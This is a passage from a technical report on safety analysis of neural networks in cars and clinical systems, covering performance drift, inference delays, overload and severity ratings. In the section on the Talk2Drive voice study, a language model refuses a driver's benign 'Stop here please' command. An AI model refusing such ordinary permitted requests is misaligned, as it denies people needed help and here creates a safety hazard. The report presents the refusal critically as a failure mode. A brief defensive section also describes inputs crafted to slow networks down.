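| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 15% |

In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence π (the share of patients who have the disease), the share of alarms that are correct is sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)). The network has not changed and recognises sick and healthy patients as well as before, but the share of its alarms that are false has risen from one in three to roughly five in six. Overall accuracy has also risen slightly, from 94.5% to 94.95%, so a team that monitored only accuracy would think the network had improved.

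The window has to be long enough to distinguish a decline from bad luck. Suppose the sign reader gets exactly 95% of limit changes right, the minimum in F4, and its accuracy then falls to 92%. The team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of labelled cases it needs is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.92 × 0.08)) / (0.95 − 0.92)]² ≈ 380

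The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. If the team can label ten cases a day, it needs 38 days. The matching threshold is about 93%, so the team should investigate if fewer than 354 of the 380 limits are correct. The monthly accuracy checks suggested in F4 would require about 13 labels a day.

Small declines take far longer to detect. Detecting a fall from 95% to 85% would take about 43 labels, but detecting a fall to 94% would take about 3,100, or ten months at ten a day. Repeating the test also increases the risk of a false alarm. With a 5% risk each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. To reduce that yearly chance to 5% while keeping the same chance of detecting a fall to 92%, the team would need about 710 labels for each monthly test. It may be more sensible to accept an occasional false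 alarm, as long as an alarm starts an investigation and does not switch anything off.

An average can also hide where the decline is. If 5% of signs are electronic and accuracy on them falls from 95% to 35%, overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 92%. The team would need hundreds of randomly chosen signs to notice the overall decline, but ten electronic signs would probably be enough to reveal the problem with that type. Measuring accuracy separately for each type of sign is therefore worthwhile, at least for the types that analysts already suspect.

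### Deployed models that lost performance

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in American healthcare that closely resembles the X-ray example. The Veterans Health Administration uses a score to estimate each patient's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. The algorithm is a logistic regression, which is simpler than a neural network but also has fixed weights once trained. The researchers applied the original weights to 27.8 million yearly records from 7.2 million veterans and checked what happened to the patients.

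Among the highest-scoring tenth of patients, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. Kolla and colleagues estimate that there were 18,288 additional false positives in this period. They found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores, before the pandemic.

Most of this decline seems to have occurred because fewer patients had the outcome. The share of all patients who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The score always flags a tenth of patients, so when fewer patients have the outcome, more of the flagged ones must be false positives. In 2016 the flagged group included about 48% of all the patients who later had the outcome. If it had still included 48% in 2020, the share of correct flags would have fallen to about 14.4%, almost exactly the observed figure. The algorithm therefore remained about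 as good at finding high-risk patients. The lower outcome rate would also explain why removing the input variables that had shifted most did not reduce the drift.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) found a different sort of decline in four clinical AI systems at a large healthcare organisation. The study followed them for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds. Its measures included AUROC and the calibration slope. AUROC is the probability that a system gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The calibration slope should be 1, and a lower value means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low.

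| System | AUROC before deployment, in the first six months, and later | Calibration slope before deployment, in the first six months, and later |
|---|---|---|
| A. Patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B. Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C. Diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D. Risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first six months, AUROC barely changed in three of the four systems, but calibration was already getting worse in all of them. A hospital that checked only AUROC would have missed this in the sepsis system. Calibration matters because staff act when a patient's predicted risk crosses a threshold, and if the predicted risks are too high or too low, the wrong number of patients will cross it.

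Missing and late data were more strongly associated with the decline in calibration than changes in patient demographics were. In systems A and B, for example, more laboratory results were still pending when the model made its prediction. This is arguably good news, because a hospital can fix its data supply without changing the model.

The study covers only four anonymous systems in one organisation and shows associations, not causes. The initial drop may also reflect a change of setting rather than a change over time. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes temporal drift from "setting drift", which occurs when a model moves from its developers' data to a different setting. The further decline after the first six months is better evidence that conditions kept changing.

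Neither study shows how common drift is. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites an investigation by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but warns against reading this figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. It should not be read as the share of sign readers that will degrade either.

### What each kind of monitoring misses

A team can monitor the network's inputs, its outputs or its labelled outcomes, which are outputs that somebody has compared with the correct answers.

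| Monitored data | Example for the sign reader | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Brightness of images; share of electronic signs | Data drift, almost at once | Concept drift in which the images stay the same |
| Outputs | Share of each limit; share of "unknown" | A sudden change in what the network reports | Errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of 30s read as 80 and 80s read as 30 |
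| Labelled outcomes | Share of limit changes reported correctly | Any decline that is large enough for the sample | Failures on rare signs; anything that has happened since the last labels |

Input monitoring is fast but does not show whether a change affects accuracy. A fleet that moves from Spain to Norway will send back darker images, and the network may still read them correctly. Output monitoring does not distinguish the network's errors from real changes on the road. If the network reports twice as many 30 limits as last year, it may be misreading signs, or towns may have installed more 30 signs. If a country lowers the limit implied by a town's name sign, neither the images nor the network's outputs change, so only comparing the outputs with the new correct limits reveals the errors.

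The correct answers needed to check a model's predictions, called labels, arrive late. For Kopanitsa's systems, they took one to three days for patient deterioration and two to eight weeks for diagnoses. If labels for the sign reader took two weeks to arrive, detecting the fall from 95% to 92% would take 52 days instead of 38. In the hospitals, missing and late inputs were visible immediately and tended to increase before or alongside the decline in calibration, so they could serve as an early warning, and the labels could later confirm whether anything had gone wrong.

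Automation can also remove the labels. If a radiologist reads every X-ray, the hospital can compare the radiologist's reports with the network's. If the network reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, the hospital can no longer make that comparison for them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should still read a random selection of these X-rays.

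The selection for the sign reader should also be random. Driver overrides of the cruise control are easy to count, but drivers are more likely to notice a car that brakes for no reason than one that drifts 10 km/h over the limit. Disagreements with a digital map are also easy to count, but maps go out of date, and an old map could make a good sign reader appear to decline.

These problems remain unsolved. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report on three workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a review of 87 papers. The difficulties practitioners raised included detecting drift, finding reliable correct answers, choosing a baseline, and deciding how far performance may depart from it.

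### Retraining and planned changes

Retraining the network on recent data is sometimes the wrong response to drift. If laboratory results arrive late, the hospital should speed them up. If a disease has become rarer, adjusting the alarm threshold may be enough. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends setting thresholds for action in advance, finding the precise cause of a decline before choosing a remedy, and repeating every pre-deployment test after a change to the model. *High Time for Pathology AI* also recommends having a plan for returning to the old version.

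A retrained network can get cases wrong that its predecessor got right, even if its average accuracy has improved. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls these errors "negative flips". Suppose the old sign reader gets 950 of 1,000 test signs right. The new one corrects 30 of the old mistakes but makes 20 new ones, so it scores 960. If the corrected mistakes were mostly "unknown" outputs and the new ones are speed limits of 30 read as 80, the update has made the car more dangerous despite the higher score. Engineers should compare the two versions sign by sign and examine every new mistake.

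Regulators have started to set out how manufacturers should manage such changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives non-binding advice on these plans for medical devices that contain AI. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The current version, from August 2025, keeps these three parts.

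Under the 2024 text, manufacturers should specify what triggers retraining, such as observed drift, and keep the test data separate from the training data. They should compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one, so that a series of small losses does not go unnoticed. If each update were allowed to be half a percentage point worse than the last, six updates could lower performance from 95% to 92% without any of them failing its test. If a change does not meet the criteria set in advance, and the change itself is the cause, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change.

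Such a plan controls the changes that a manufacturer makes, but drift happens even without them, so the FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance over time. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on operation, which covers collecting data from the road, evaluating risks, and retraining followed by new validation and approval. Scholz and colleagues add that any update to the model or its configuration must trigger a reassessment of the safety assumptions. The analyst therefore has to reopen the worksheet after each update, including the rows for failures that the old version never produced.

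### The worksheet row

This row needs an extra line for the measure, window and threshold. If a fall in F4 turns out to be caused by a faulty camera, the analyst should record that fault in the camera's rows.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | F4. Stay accurate |
| Category | Degraded performance |
| Deviation | The share of limit changes that the network reports correctly falls from 95% to 92% |
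| Measure, window and threshold | Correct limits as a share of limit changes, in total and for each type of sign; 380 randomly chosen changes a month across the fleet; investigate if fewer than 354 are correct |
| Possible causes | New sign designs; a law that changes what a sign means; a replacement camera with different colours; winter weather; an update from the supplier |
| Effects | More missed and wrong limits, with the effects already listed for each, although no single journey looks unusual |
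| Detection or containment | Labels for a random sample; disagreements with a digital map; changes in the share of "unknown". A check on individual readings does not detect the decline |
| Recommended design change | Record the software version with each reading. Compare each month with the same month a year earlier and with the approval tests. Find the cause before retraining, and test a new version against both the original and the current one |
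| Hazard level | Open until the team has rated severity and frequency |

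## Delayed response: overload at inference time

A neural network can read a speed limit sign correctly but report the limit too late. A delay is easiest to judge as a distance. At 80 km/h a car travels about 22 metres per second, so if a reading takes one second, the car has moved about 22 metres by the time the network reports the limit.

Delay also makes the distance output less accurate. F3 tolerates an error of 5 metres, which the car covers in 225 milliseconds. If a reading takes longer than that and nothing corrects for the car's movement, the distance is out of tolerance when it arrives, even if the network measured it accurately. Engineers can correct for this if every image includes its capture time.

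Inference is only part of the delay. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), which times a model for guiding drones, notes that its benchmark excludes delays from camera exposure, data transport, scheduling and the response of the motors and airframe. An analyst should therefore measure the delay from when the camera captures the image.

### Average, tail and worst case

Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, timed several networks on small computers of the kind used in vehicles. Their figures for LaneNet, which finds lane markings, show how four common terms differ:

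| Term | Meaning | LaneNet |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The latest time at which the output is still useful | 100 ms, for a car in town at 40 km/h |
| Average latency | The mean time from input to output | 82 ms |
| Tail latency | The time within which a stated share of runs finish, such as 95% or 99% | Under 160 ms for 95% of runs |
| Worst-case time | The longest that a run could ever take | Unknown; the longest observed run took 340 ms |

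LaneNet's average inference time meets the deadline, but its slowest inferences miss it. Even a requirement to meet the deadline 99% of the time can be too loose for a camera, because at 30 images a second the network would still miss it about once every 3.3 seconds.

Accuracy figures usually don't account for late answers. *Quality at the Tail of Machine Learning Inference* (2022) gives the example of a network that is 81.5% accurate with no time limit. When answers that take longer than 472 ms, the 99th-percentile response time, no longer count, its accuracy falls by as much as 1.7 percentage points.

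Engineers seldom know the true worst-case time, so they often use the longest one they have observed. Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) did this in *Agentic Driving Coach* for a simulated driving instructor based on Llama 3 language models. They ran each model 300 times and set its deadline to the time of its slowest run, which was 186 ms for the smallest model, 250 ms for the middle one and 613 ms for the largest. The models still missed some deadlines in the simulations, which included slowing down for a speed-limit sign.

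Some misses were to be expected. Even if conditions never change, the next run has a 1 in 301 chance of being slower than all of the previous 300. The coach requested an answer every 100 ms, so this chance alone would cause a miss about every 30 seconds. Conditions did change, and Prahlad and colleagues blame the misses on the frequent requests, interference from the rest of the program, and slower inference when the car's speed was changing.

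### Where the time goes

Some networks do the same amount of work on every image. YOLOv3, an object detector that Liu and colleagues tested, considers a fixed number of candidate boxes, and its speed was much the same in cities and on open roads. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain something and then examines each one, so a crowded street takes longer than an empty one. The time it spent on the last stage of processing rose with the number of objects it detected, with a correlation of 0.98.

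This can make a fast response misleading. When Liu and colleagues added simulated rain to the images, Faster R-CNN's average time fell from 321 ms in dry conditions to 309 ms in the heaviest rain, because it proposed fewer objects. An engineer who measured only response time would have seen a small improvement.

For models that generate text or movements step by step, response time depends mainly on the number of steps. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 robot models that turn camera images and instructions into actions. It approximates the time for generating actions as the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. On a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough to fit on a robot, a full call took between 77 ms and 6.3 seconds. Call times for two models of similar size, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-0, differed by a factor of 53. VLA-0 writes its actions as 208 tokens (words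 or fragments of text), one at a time. The number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation in time between models, so choosing a smaller model is not a reliable way to meet a deadline.

The number of tokens may also have no useful upper limit. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short explanation before it plans a path. On a desktop machine, the model wrote 10.12 tokens a second. No explanation in the tests was longer than 20 tokens, which takes about 2 seconds, but the software permits 256, which would take about 25 seconds. A hazard analysis has to use the longer time unless somebody lowers the token limit.

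Inference time also depends on the processor's speed and what else is running on the computer. Liu and colleagues found that YOLOv3's inference times varied by about 2% of their average when it ran alone, and by about 15% when a second network shared the machine. They had closed all other programs and fixed the processor at its highest speed. In a car, however, a hot processor may slow itself down to avoid damage. If its speed falls by a quarter, a network that took 30 ms takes 40 ms.

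A model on a remote computer adds the delay of the connection, which may fail entirely in a tunnel.

### How a 7-millisecond shortfall becomes two seconds

Suppose the sign reader's network now takes 40 ms per image while the camera delivers one every 33 ms. If the software keeps every image and processes them in order, each image waits 7 ms longer than the one before:

wait after n images = n × (40 − 33) ms

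| Images since the overload began | Time since it began | Wait | Distance covered at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second | 0.21 seconds | 5 metres |
| 100 | 3.3 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 16 metres |
| 300 | 9.9 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 47 metres |
| 770 | 25 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 120 metres |

Each run takes 40 ms, so timing the network on one image at a time would reveal no problem.

A limit that has not arrived 2.0 seconds after the sign counts as missing, so a long enough overload turns a delayed response into a loss of function. For a reading made 75 metres before the sign, this happens when its wait reaches 5.4 seconds, after about 25 seconds of overload.

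The delay also continues after its cause is gone. If the processor cools and the network speeds up to 25 ms per image, the backlog shrinks by only 8 ms with each new image. Clearing a 2.1-second backlog takes about 260 images, or nearly 9 seconds.

Dropping images removes the backlog. If the network always takes the newest image and discards the others, its readings are never more than about 73 ms old. But it skips 17.5% of the images, and each skipped image is a loss of function for F1. F2 will usually still work, because the network processes about 25 images of a sign that is in view for one second. If the network slowed to 400 ms per image, it would process only two or three, and a single misreading could decide the result.

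The delay depends on which images the software drops. A queue that holds ten images and rejects new ones when full still makes each image it accepts wait about 0.4 seconds, because it keeps the oldest images and discards newer ones.

Such overload can be the normal state of a system. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) estimates that the robot model π0 runs 19 times a second on the Jetson Thor, below the frame rate of most cameras. With a 30-frame-per-second camera, the model would have to skip 11 frames every second.

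### Thirty spoken commands

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) measures delay in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that lets a driver control a car by voice. Talk2Drive transcribes the driver's speech with a program called Whisper. A language model then interprets the text and selects a script that controls the vehicle.

For each of four language models, the researchers spoke 30 standard commands into a laptop, ten each for a motorway, an intersection and a car park. They compared each model's choice of script with that of a simple keyword-matching rule. They stress that the rule is only a consistent point of comparison, since a model's choice may be right even when it differs from the rule's.

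| Model | Average total time | Longest total time | Distance at 50 km/h, average and longest | Agreement with the keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 seconds | 4.62 seconds | 25 and 64 metres | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.09 seconds | 4.55 seconds | 43 and 63 metres | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 seconds | 5.24 seconds | 51 and 73 metres | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.50 seconds for the language model alone | 105.07 seconds | At least 243 and 1,459 metres | 63.3% |

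Gemini 3 Flash Preview is a reasoning model, which generates intermediate steps before it answers. In the slowest case, a car at 50 km/h would have travelled almost a kilometre and a half before the system responded. Feakins and colleagues also tried Gemini 3 Pro Preview but abandoned it because it was too slow. They conclude that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for automotive contexts. That is too broad a claim to base on one configuration, although it is fair for any model whose reasoning time has no limit.

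Speech recognition alone took between 1.19 and 1.63 seconds on average, so a car at 50 km/h would travel at least 16.5 metres before responding, even if the language model took no time.

The most worrying result was a refusal. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models and the keyword rule all produced a decision to stop. Feakins and colleagues treat refusals and slow answers as two causes of one hazardous event, delayed steering. In the worksheet, however, the refusal belongs under loss of function, because waiting longer would not have produced the required output. A faster computer would only make the refusal arrive sooner, but a keyword rule running alongside the language model could have stopped the car.

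Feakins and colleagues say that 30 commands are too few to generalise from and that they meant to show that such failures can happen, not how often. A delay that affects one command in 100 has a 74% chance of never appearing in 30. If the refusal was the only one in GPT-3.5 Turbo's 30 commands, its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. The comparison between models is also rough, because the researchers spoke the commands again for each model and Whisper made different mistakes each time. In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, Whisper returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model chose a lane change to the left.

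### Newer models in vehicles and robots

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four newer models drove a real Toyota Corolla around cones in an empty car park, with a person ready to brake. The models received camera images and set the steering and speed, and the car kept moving while they computed the next command. The median time from a model's previous action to its next driving command was 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.5 for Grok 4.6 and 22.2 for Claude Fable 5.1.

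The car typically rolled about 4 metres between GPT-6 Astra's last image and its command taking effect. Grok 4.6 once issued a command 17 seconds after its last image, by which time the car had moved 7.4 metres. These distances are short only because the harness capped requested speeds at 3.5 metres per second. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the 127-metre course, taking nearly five minutes on its second attempt. Each model had only one independent trial, and the times include delays from the software around the model and a phone connection.

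Models built for driving are faster, but not always fast enough:

- *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports 99 ms for NVIDIA's driving model on a powerful graphics card, just inside what it calls the typical requirement of 100 ms.
- *FlashDrive* (2026) starts from 704 ms for the Alpamayo 1 model and reduces it to 155 ms.
- Jeon and colleagues measured about 4 seconds for Alpamayo 1 on their desktop machine.
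- *Trailblazer-F* (2026) speeds up two other driving models on a computer mounted in a vehicle, from an average of 1.71 seconds to 0.87 and from 5.11 to 3.73.

A car at 50 km/h travels between 1.4 and 71 metres in these times. The three Alpamayo figures differ by a factor of 40, so a published time for a model is of little use without details of the hardware and software used to measure it. The analyst needs a measurement on the computer that will go into the car, with everything else running.

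A model may also generate actions fast enough for a robot but react slowly to changes around it. Xu and colleagues count a robot model as keeping up if it generates actions as fast as the robot performs them, at 20 a second, and 10 of their 19 configurations met this standard. Some models generate 50 actions at once, enough for 2.5 seconds of movement, so the last action relies on an image more than 2.5 seconds old. That delay may be harmless when a robot is folding a towel, but not when a child runs into the road in front of a vehicle.

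### Inputs designed to slow a network down

If the amount of computation a network does depends on its input, someone can craft an input that makes it compute more than usual. This can delay the response even when the output is correct.

Timings from ordinary driving do not give a safe upper limit on response time under attack, because an attacker can choose inputs that take longer to process. The frequency of slow responses in tests is also a poor guide to the risk from an attack, which can happen at the worst moment and affect many cars at once. If several functions share a processor, an input aimed at one can delay the others, so an attack on the voice assistant could slow the sign reader.

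The analyst should list deliberate overload as a separate possible cause of delayed response. The most dependable protection is to cap computation at a fixed limit that the network cannot raise. Networks that do the same computation on every image are much less vulnerable to this kind of overload, which is a good reason to prefer one for reading signs.

### What the controls cost

Engineers have four main ways to control delay, and only some of them limit the longest time:

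| Control | How it works | Does it limit the longest time? |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget | Reduces or stops the computation so that it fits the deadline | Yes, if something outside the network enforces it |
| Early exit | Lets the network answer from a partway stage when its confidence is high | No, because hard images still take the full time |
| Admission limit | Sends only selected inputs to a slow network | It limits the queue, but not a single run |
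| Watchdog with fallback | Uses a separate timer to start a simpler response when the deadline passes | It limits the wait for a response, but not the computation |

**Time budgets** trade detail for speed. *SlackDrive* (Pei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for a driving model on 4,966 recorded scenes while the load on the processor fluctuated. It scored each plan for quality and gave zero to any plan that missed the time limit. The smaller versions of the model receive fewer visual tokens, the units of image data.

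| Version | Time per image | Score with a 180 ms limit | With 250 ms | With 340 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 226 ms | 0 | 21.3 | 52.2 |
| 432 visual tokens | 84 ms | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| 135 visual tokens | 54 ms | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| Adaptive, based on recent delays | 109 to 193 ms | 83.3 | 85.9 | 87.8 |

The full model's score implies that about three-quarters of its plans missed the 250 ms limit, even though its reported latency was 226 ms. Cutting too much computation is also dangerous. Pei and colleagues found 1,052 scenes in which the smallest version collided and the 432-token version did not. The adaptive version adjusts its computation based on how long recent images took to process. It did best at all three limits but lost its advantage when the load spiked unpredictably, because recent delays are then a poor predictor of the next one.

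For models that write text, the budget is a number of tokens. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that an answer under such a budget has the three possible outcomes in its title, and that accuracy among finished answers describes only part of the problem. Lowering Alpamayo 1's cap from 256 tokens to 20 would reduce the longest explanation from 25 seconds to 2, but an explanation that needed 30 tokens would stop partway. The response would then be incomplete instead of late, and the analyst would have to add a row for that.

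Engineers can sometimes save time with little loss of accuracy. Alpamayo 1 normally writes a separate explanation for each path it considers. Jeon and colleagues made six paths share one explanation and removed some unnecessary copying of data, which cut the time from 13.3 seconds to 4.1. Sharing the explanation increased the average error of the best path only from 0.725 to 0.743 metres. *FlashDrive* reduced the error of a single predicted path from 1.87 to 1.66 metres but increased the error of the best of six from 0.80 to 0.91. Xu and colleagues made one robot model seven times faster with better software and less precise arithmetic, but found that one of these changes could reverse a command to the robot's gripper. Engineers should therefore test a faster version as if it were a new network.

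**Early exits** mostly reduce average inference time. Suppose 80% of images take 15 ms and the other 20% need the full 50 ms. The average is 22 ms, well within the 33 ms between images. But difficult images come in runs, and during a minute of heavy snow nearly every image might take 50 ms, so the backlog would grow by 17 ms per image. Early exits also reduce accuracy when the network assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, because it stops before the later stages could correct it.

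**Admission limits** suit systems that pair a fast network with a slow one, such as the jet engine system described earlier. Wang proves that a minimum number of steps must pass between calls to the language model if the risk score that triggers them cannot jump too far in one step. However, a system that limits calls can miss critical events. If the trigger is the fast network's estimated probability of a critical event, the chance that a step contains a missed one is at most θ + ε, where θ is the threshold and ε is the largest error in the estimates.

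The guarantee is weak when critical events are rare. With θ at 2% and ε at 1%, the limit is 3% of all steps. If only 5% of steps are critical, the system could miss 60% of them and still meet the guarantee. The best of Wang's four methods had an average error of 6.1%. The largest error must be at least that big, so with these figures the system could miss every critical step and still meet the guarantee. Wang's analysis also omits queueing and worst-case time, so an engineer would still have to show that each call finishes before the next one begins.

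A watchdog must check the age of the image behind each reading, as it would for a frozen image. During the backlog described above, a reading still arrives every 40 ms, so a heartbeat check finds no fault even when each reading is two seconds old. The watchdog must also act on the result of the age check. Liu and colleagues tested a scheduler that gave each network a deadline but let late runs continue, and its timing varied more than that of the alternatives.

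The fallback can create problems of its own. In *DrivingBench*, every command expires after a set time and the car then brakes, which is sensible at walking pace. But the Corolla took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete most of a steering change from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds when already rolling, so each stop made the next turn harder. Prahlad and colleagues suggest emergency braking or pulling over when their language model misses a deadline. On a motorway, emergency braking for one late reading would probably be more dangerous than the delay. They also show why nobody should choose a model for its speed alone. The smallest Llama model was the fastest, but the car it was coaching drove past the stop sign.

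### The worksheet row

The row uses the overload example, with the car approaching a 50 sign at 80 km/h.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | F2. Report the limit |
| Category | Delayed response |
| Deviation | The network should report the limit 75 metres before the sign, but the image waits 2.1 seconds in a queue and the reading arrives 28 metres before it |
| Timing measure | Age of each reading, from image capture to arrival at the cruise control; record the 99.9th percentile and the longest time |
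| Possible causes | Another program on the same processor; a hot computer that slows itself down; a software update that adds work; an input designed to slow the network |
| Effects | Braking at 2 metres per second squared, the car passes the sign at about 70 km/h and reaches 50 about 47 metres later. Unless software corrects for the delay, the reported distance is also 47 metres too long |
| Detection or containment | A watchdog that checks the age of each image; comparison with a digital map. A heartbeat check does not detect it |
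| Recommended design change | Process only the newest image. Reject readings more than 200 ms old, and if none is fresh enough, use the map's limit and tell the driver. Test with a hot computer and every other program running |
| Hazard level | Open until the team has rated severity and frequency |

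## Rating severity and frequency

The hazard level is still blank in every worksheet row for the sign reader. To fill it in, the team has to judge how much harm the failure could do and how often it will happen. Engineers have established scales for harm, though carmakers and aircraft makers use different ones. Frequency is much harder to judge for a neural network.

### Ratings for cars and aircraft

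ISO 26262 rates each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes how easily the driver or other people could still avoid the harm.

Together, the three classes determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. A higher level requires more rigorous development. Hazards that fall below A receive the rating QM, for "quality management", which means that a company's ordinary quality processes are enough. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce the full table of 36 combinations. A shortcut gives the same results for every one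 of them, which is to add up the three class numbers:

| Severity + exposure + controllability | Rating |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | QM |
| 7 | A |
| 8 | B |
| 9 | C |
| 10 | D |

Some kinds of unwanted self-steering reach D, while the failure of both rear lights is an A.

Exposure does not depend on how often the component fails. A sign reader that misreads one sign in 100 gets the same ASIL as one that misreads one in a million, if their cars drive on the same roads. The ASIL sets how much engineers must do to prevent the failure, but for a neural network it does not establish how often the failure will still happen.

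Aircraft makers attach a number to each level of severity. They call a hazard a failure condition, and the worse its effects, the rarer it has to be. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, show the usual bands:

| Failure condition | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|
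| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A |

In one example, severity ratings set frequency limits for a notional aircraft that lands itself. Losing the estimate of height above the ground is hazardous, so it may happen in no more than 1 in 10 million approaches. A wrong pitch angle is catastrophic, so its limit is 1 in a billion. The aircraft's neural network finds the runway in camera images, and failing to find it is rated only as major, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 approaches. This limit is looser because the aircraft also navigates by GPS and radio signals, and because other software checks whether the runway's corners make geometric sense.

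The runway limit is ten times looser than the limit for major failures in the table of bands, but it applies per approach rather than per flight hour. A system that just meets the runway limit would also meet the hourly limit if the aircraft made one approach in a ten-hour flight, but not if it landed every hour. An analyst who copies a target from another project should therefore check its unit.

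### Simulated crossings with distorted perception

Analysts rating severity usually have to imagine what the system would do after a failure, but Nascimento and colleagues measured it in a simulator. In their simulation, a self-driving car starts 250 metres from an intersection without traffic lights, while five cars with right of way approach on the cross street at up to 54 km/h. The self-driving car has to pick a gap between them and adjust its speed to arrive in the middle of that gap.

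The simulation distorted the list of cars that the controller received. The researchers tried six distortions in 200 combinations of type, setting, probability and duration, with about 50 runs of each combination. After discarding invalid runs, they had 18,356, of which 9,661 had the distortion software on and 8,695 had it off.

The table shows how much each distortion multiplied the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without one). The last column gives the failure category each distortion would have in the worksheet.

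| Distortion | What the controller received | Collision odds multiplied by | 95% confidence interval | Failure category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One car was missing | 5.20 | 3.91 to 6.88 | Loss of function |
| Blind region | Every car in a 40 to 60 degree sector was missing | 4.92 | 3.69 to 6.54 | Loss of function |
| Angular drift | All positions were rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 | 1.94 to 3.27 | Degraded performance |
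| Phantom | There was an extra car | 2.23 | 1.53 to 3.17 | Unintended function |
| Latency | All information was about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds old | 1.81 | 1.11 to 2.81 | Delayed response |
| Linear drift | Distances to the intersection were wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 | 0.68 to 2.74 | Degraded performance |

The effect of linear drift was not statistically significant, but the study is too small to show that this distortion is harmless. It tested linear drift at only one setting, and therefore in about 500 runs, and the published statistics imply that only about nine of those runs ended in a collision.

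The statistics imply a collision in about 1.3% of runs without any distortion. The share was about 6% with missed detections and 2% with latency.

Effects vary as much within a category as between categories, so loss of function can't simply be rated the worst category and delay the mildest. A delay of 0.3 seconds had no significant effect, while one of 0.6 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating the cars' positions to the left made no significant difference at any angle, but rotating them 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, a larger increase than the average missed detection caused. Hiding or inventing the first car in the line multiplied the odds by 6.09. Doing the same with the third car reduced them to about a quarter of their normal value, probably because of where that car was when the self-driving car crossed. An analyst should therefore rate each specific deviation, with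 its size and direction, rather than a whole category.

The multipliers also understate the effect of a distortion when it occurs. In half of the combinations, a single random draw at the start of each run determined whether the software would distort anything, with a probability between 1% and 50%. About 82% of these runs were therefore undistorted, but the analysis counts all of them as distorted. Together, the distorted and undistorted runs had 3.86 times the normal odds of a collision. If the undistorted runs crashed at the normal rate, about one in five of the distorted runs must have ended in a collision.

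A second measure in the study is less believable. Nascimento and colleagues report that the smallest distance between the self-driving car and the others, normally 8.62 metres, fell by an average of 1.73 metres in the same group of runs. If only 18% of those runs contained a distortion, the average could have fallen by no more than about 1.6 metres, even if every distortion had cut the distance to zero. The distance also fell by 1.62 metres at a distortion probability of only 1%. Something else must have differed between the runs with the software on and those with it off. The collision results do not have this problem, because the odds of a collision did not rise significantly at probabilities of 1% and 5%, and then rose steadily to 8.53 times normal at 50%.

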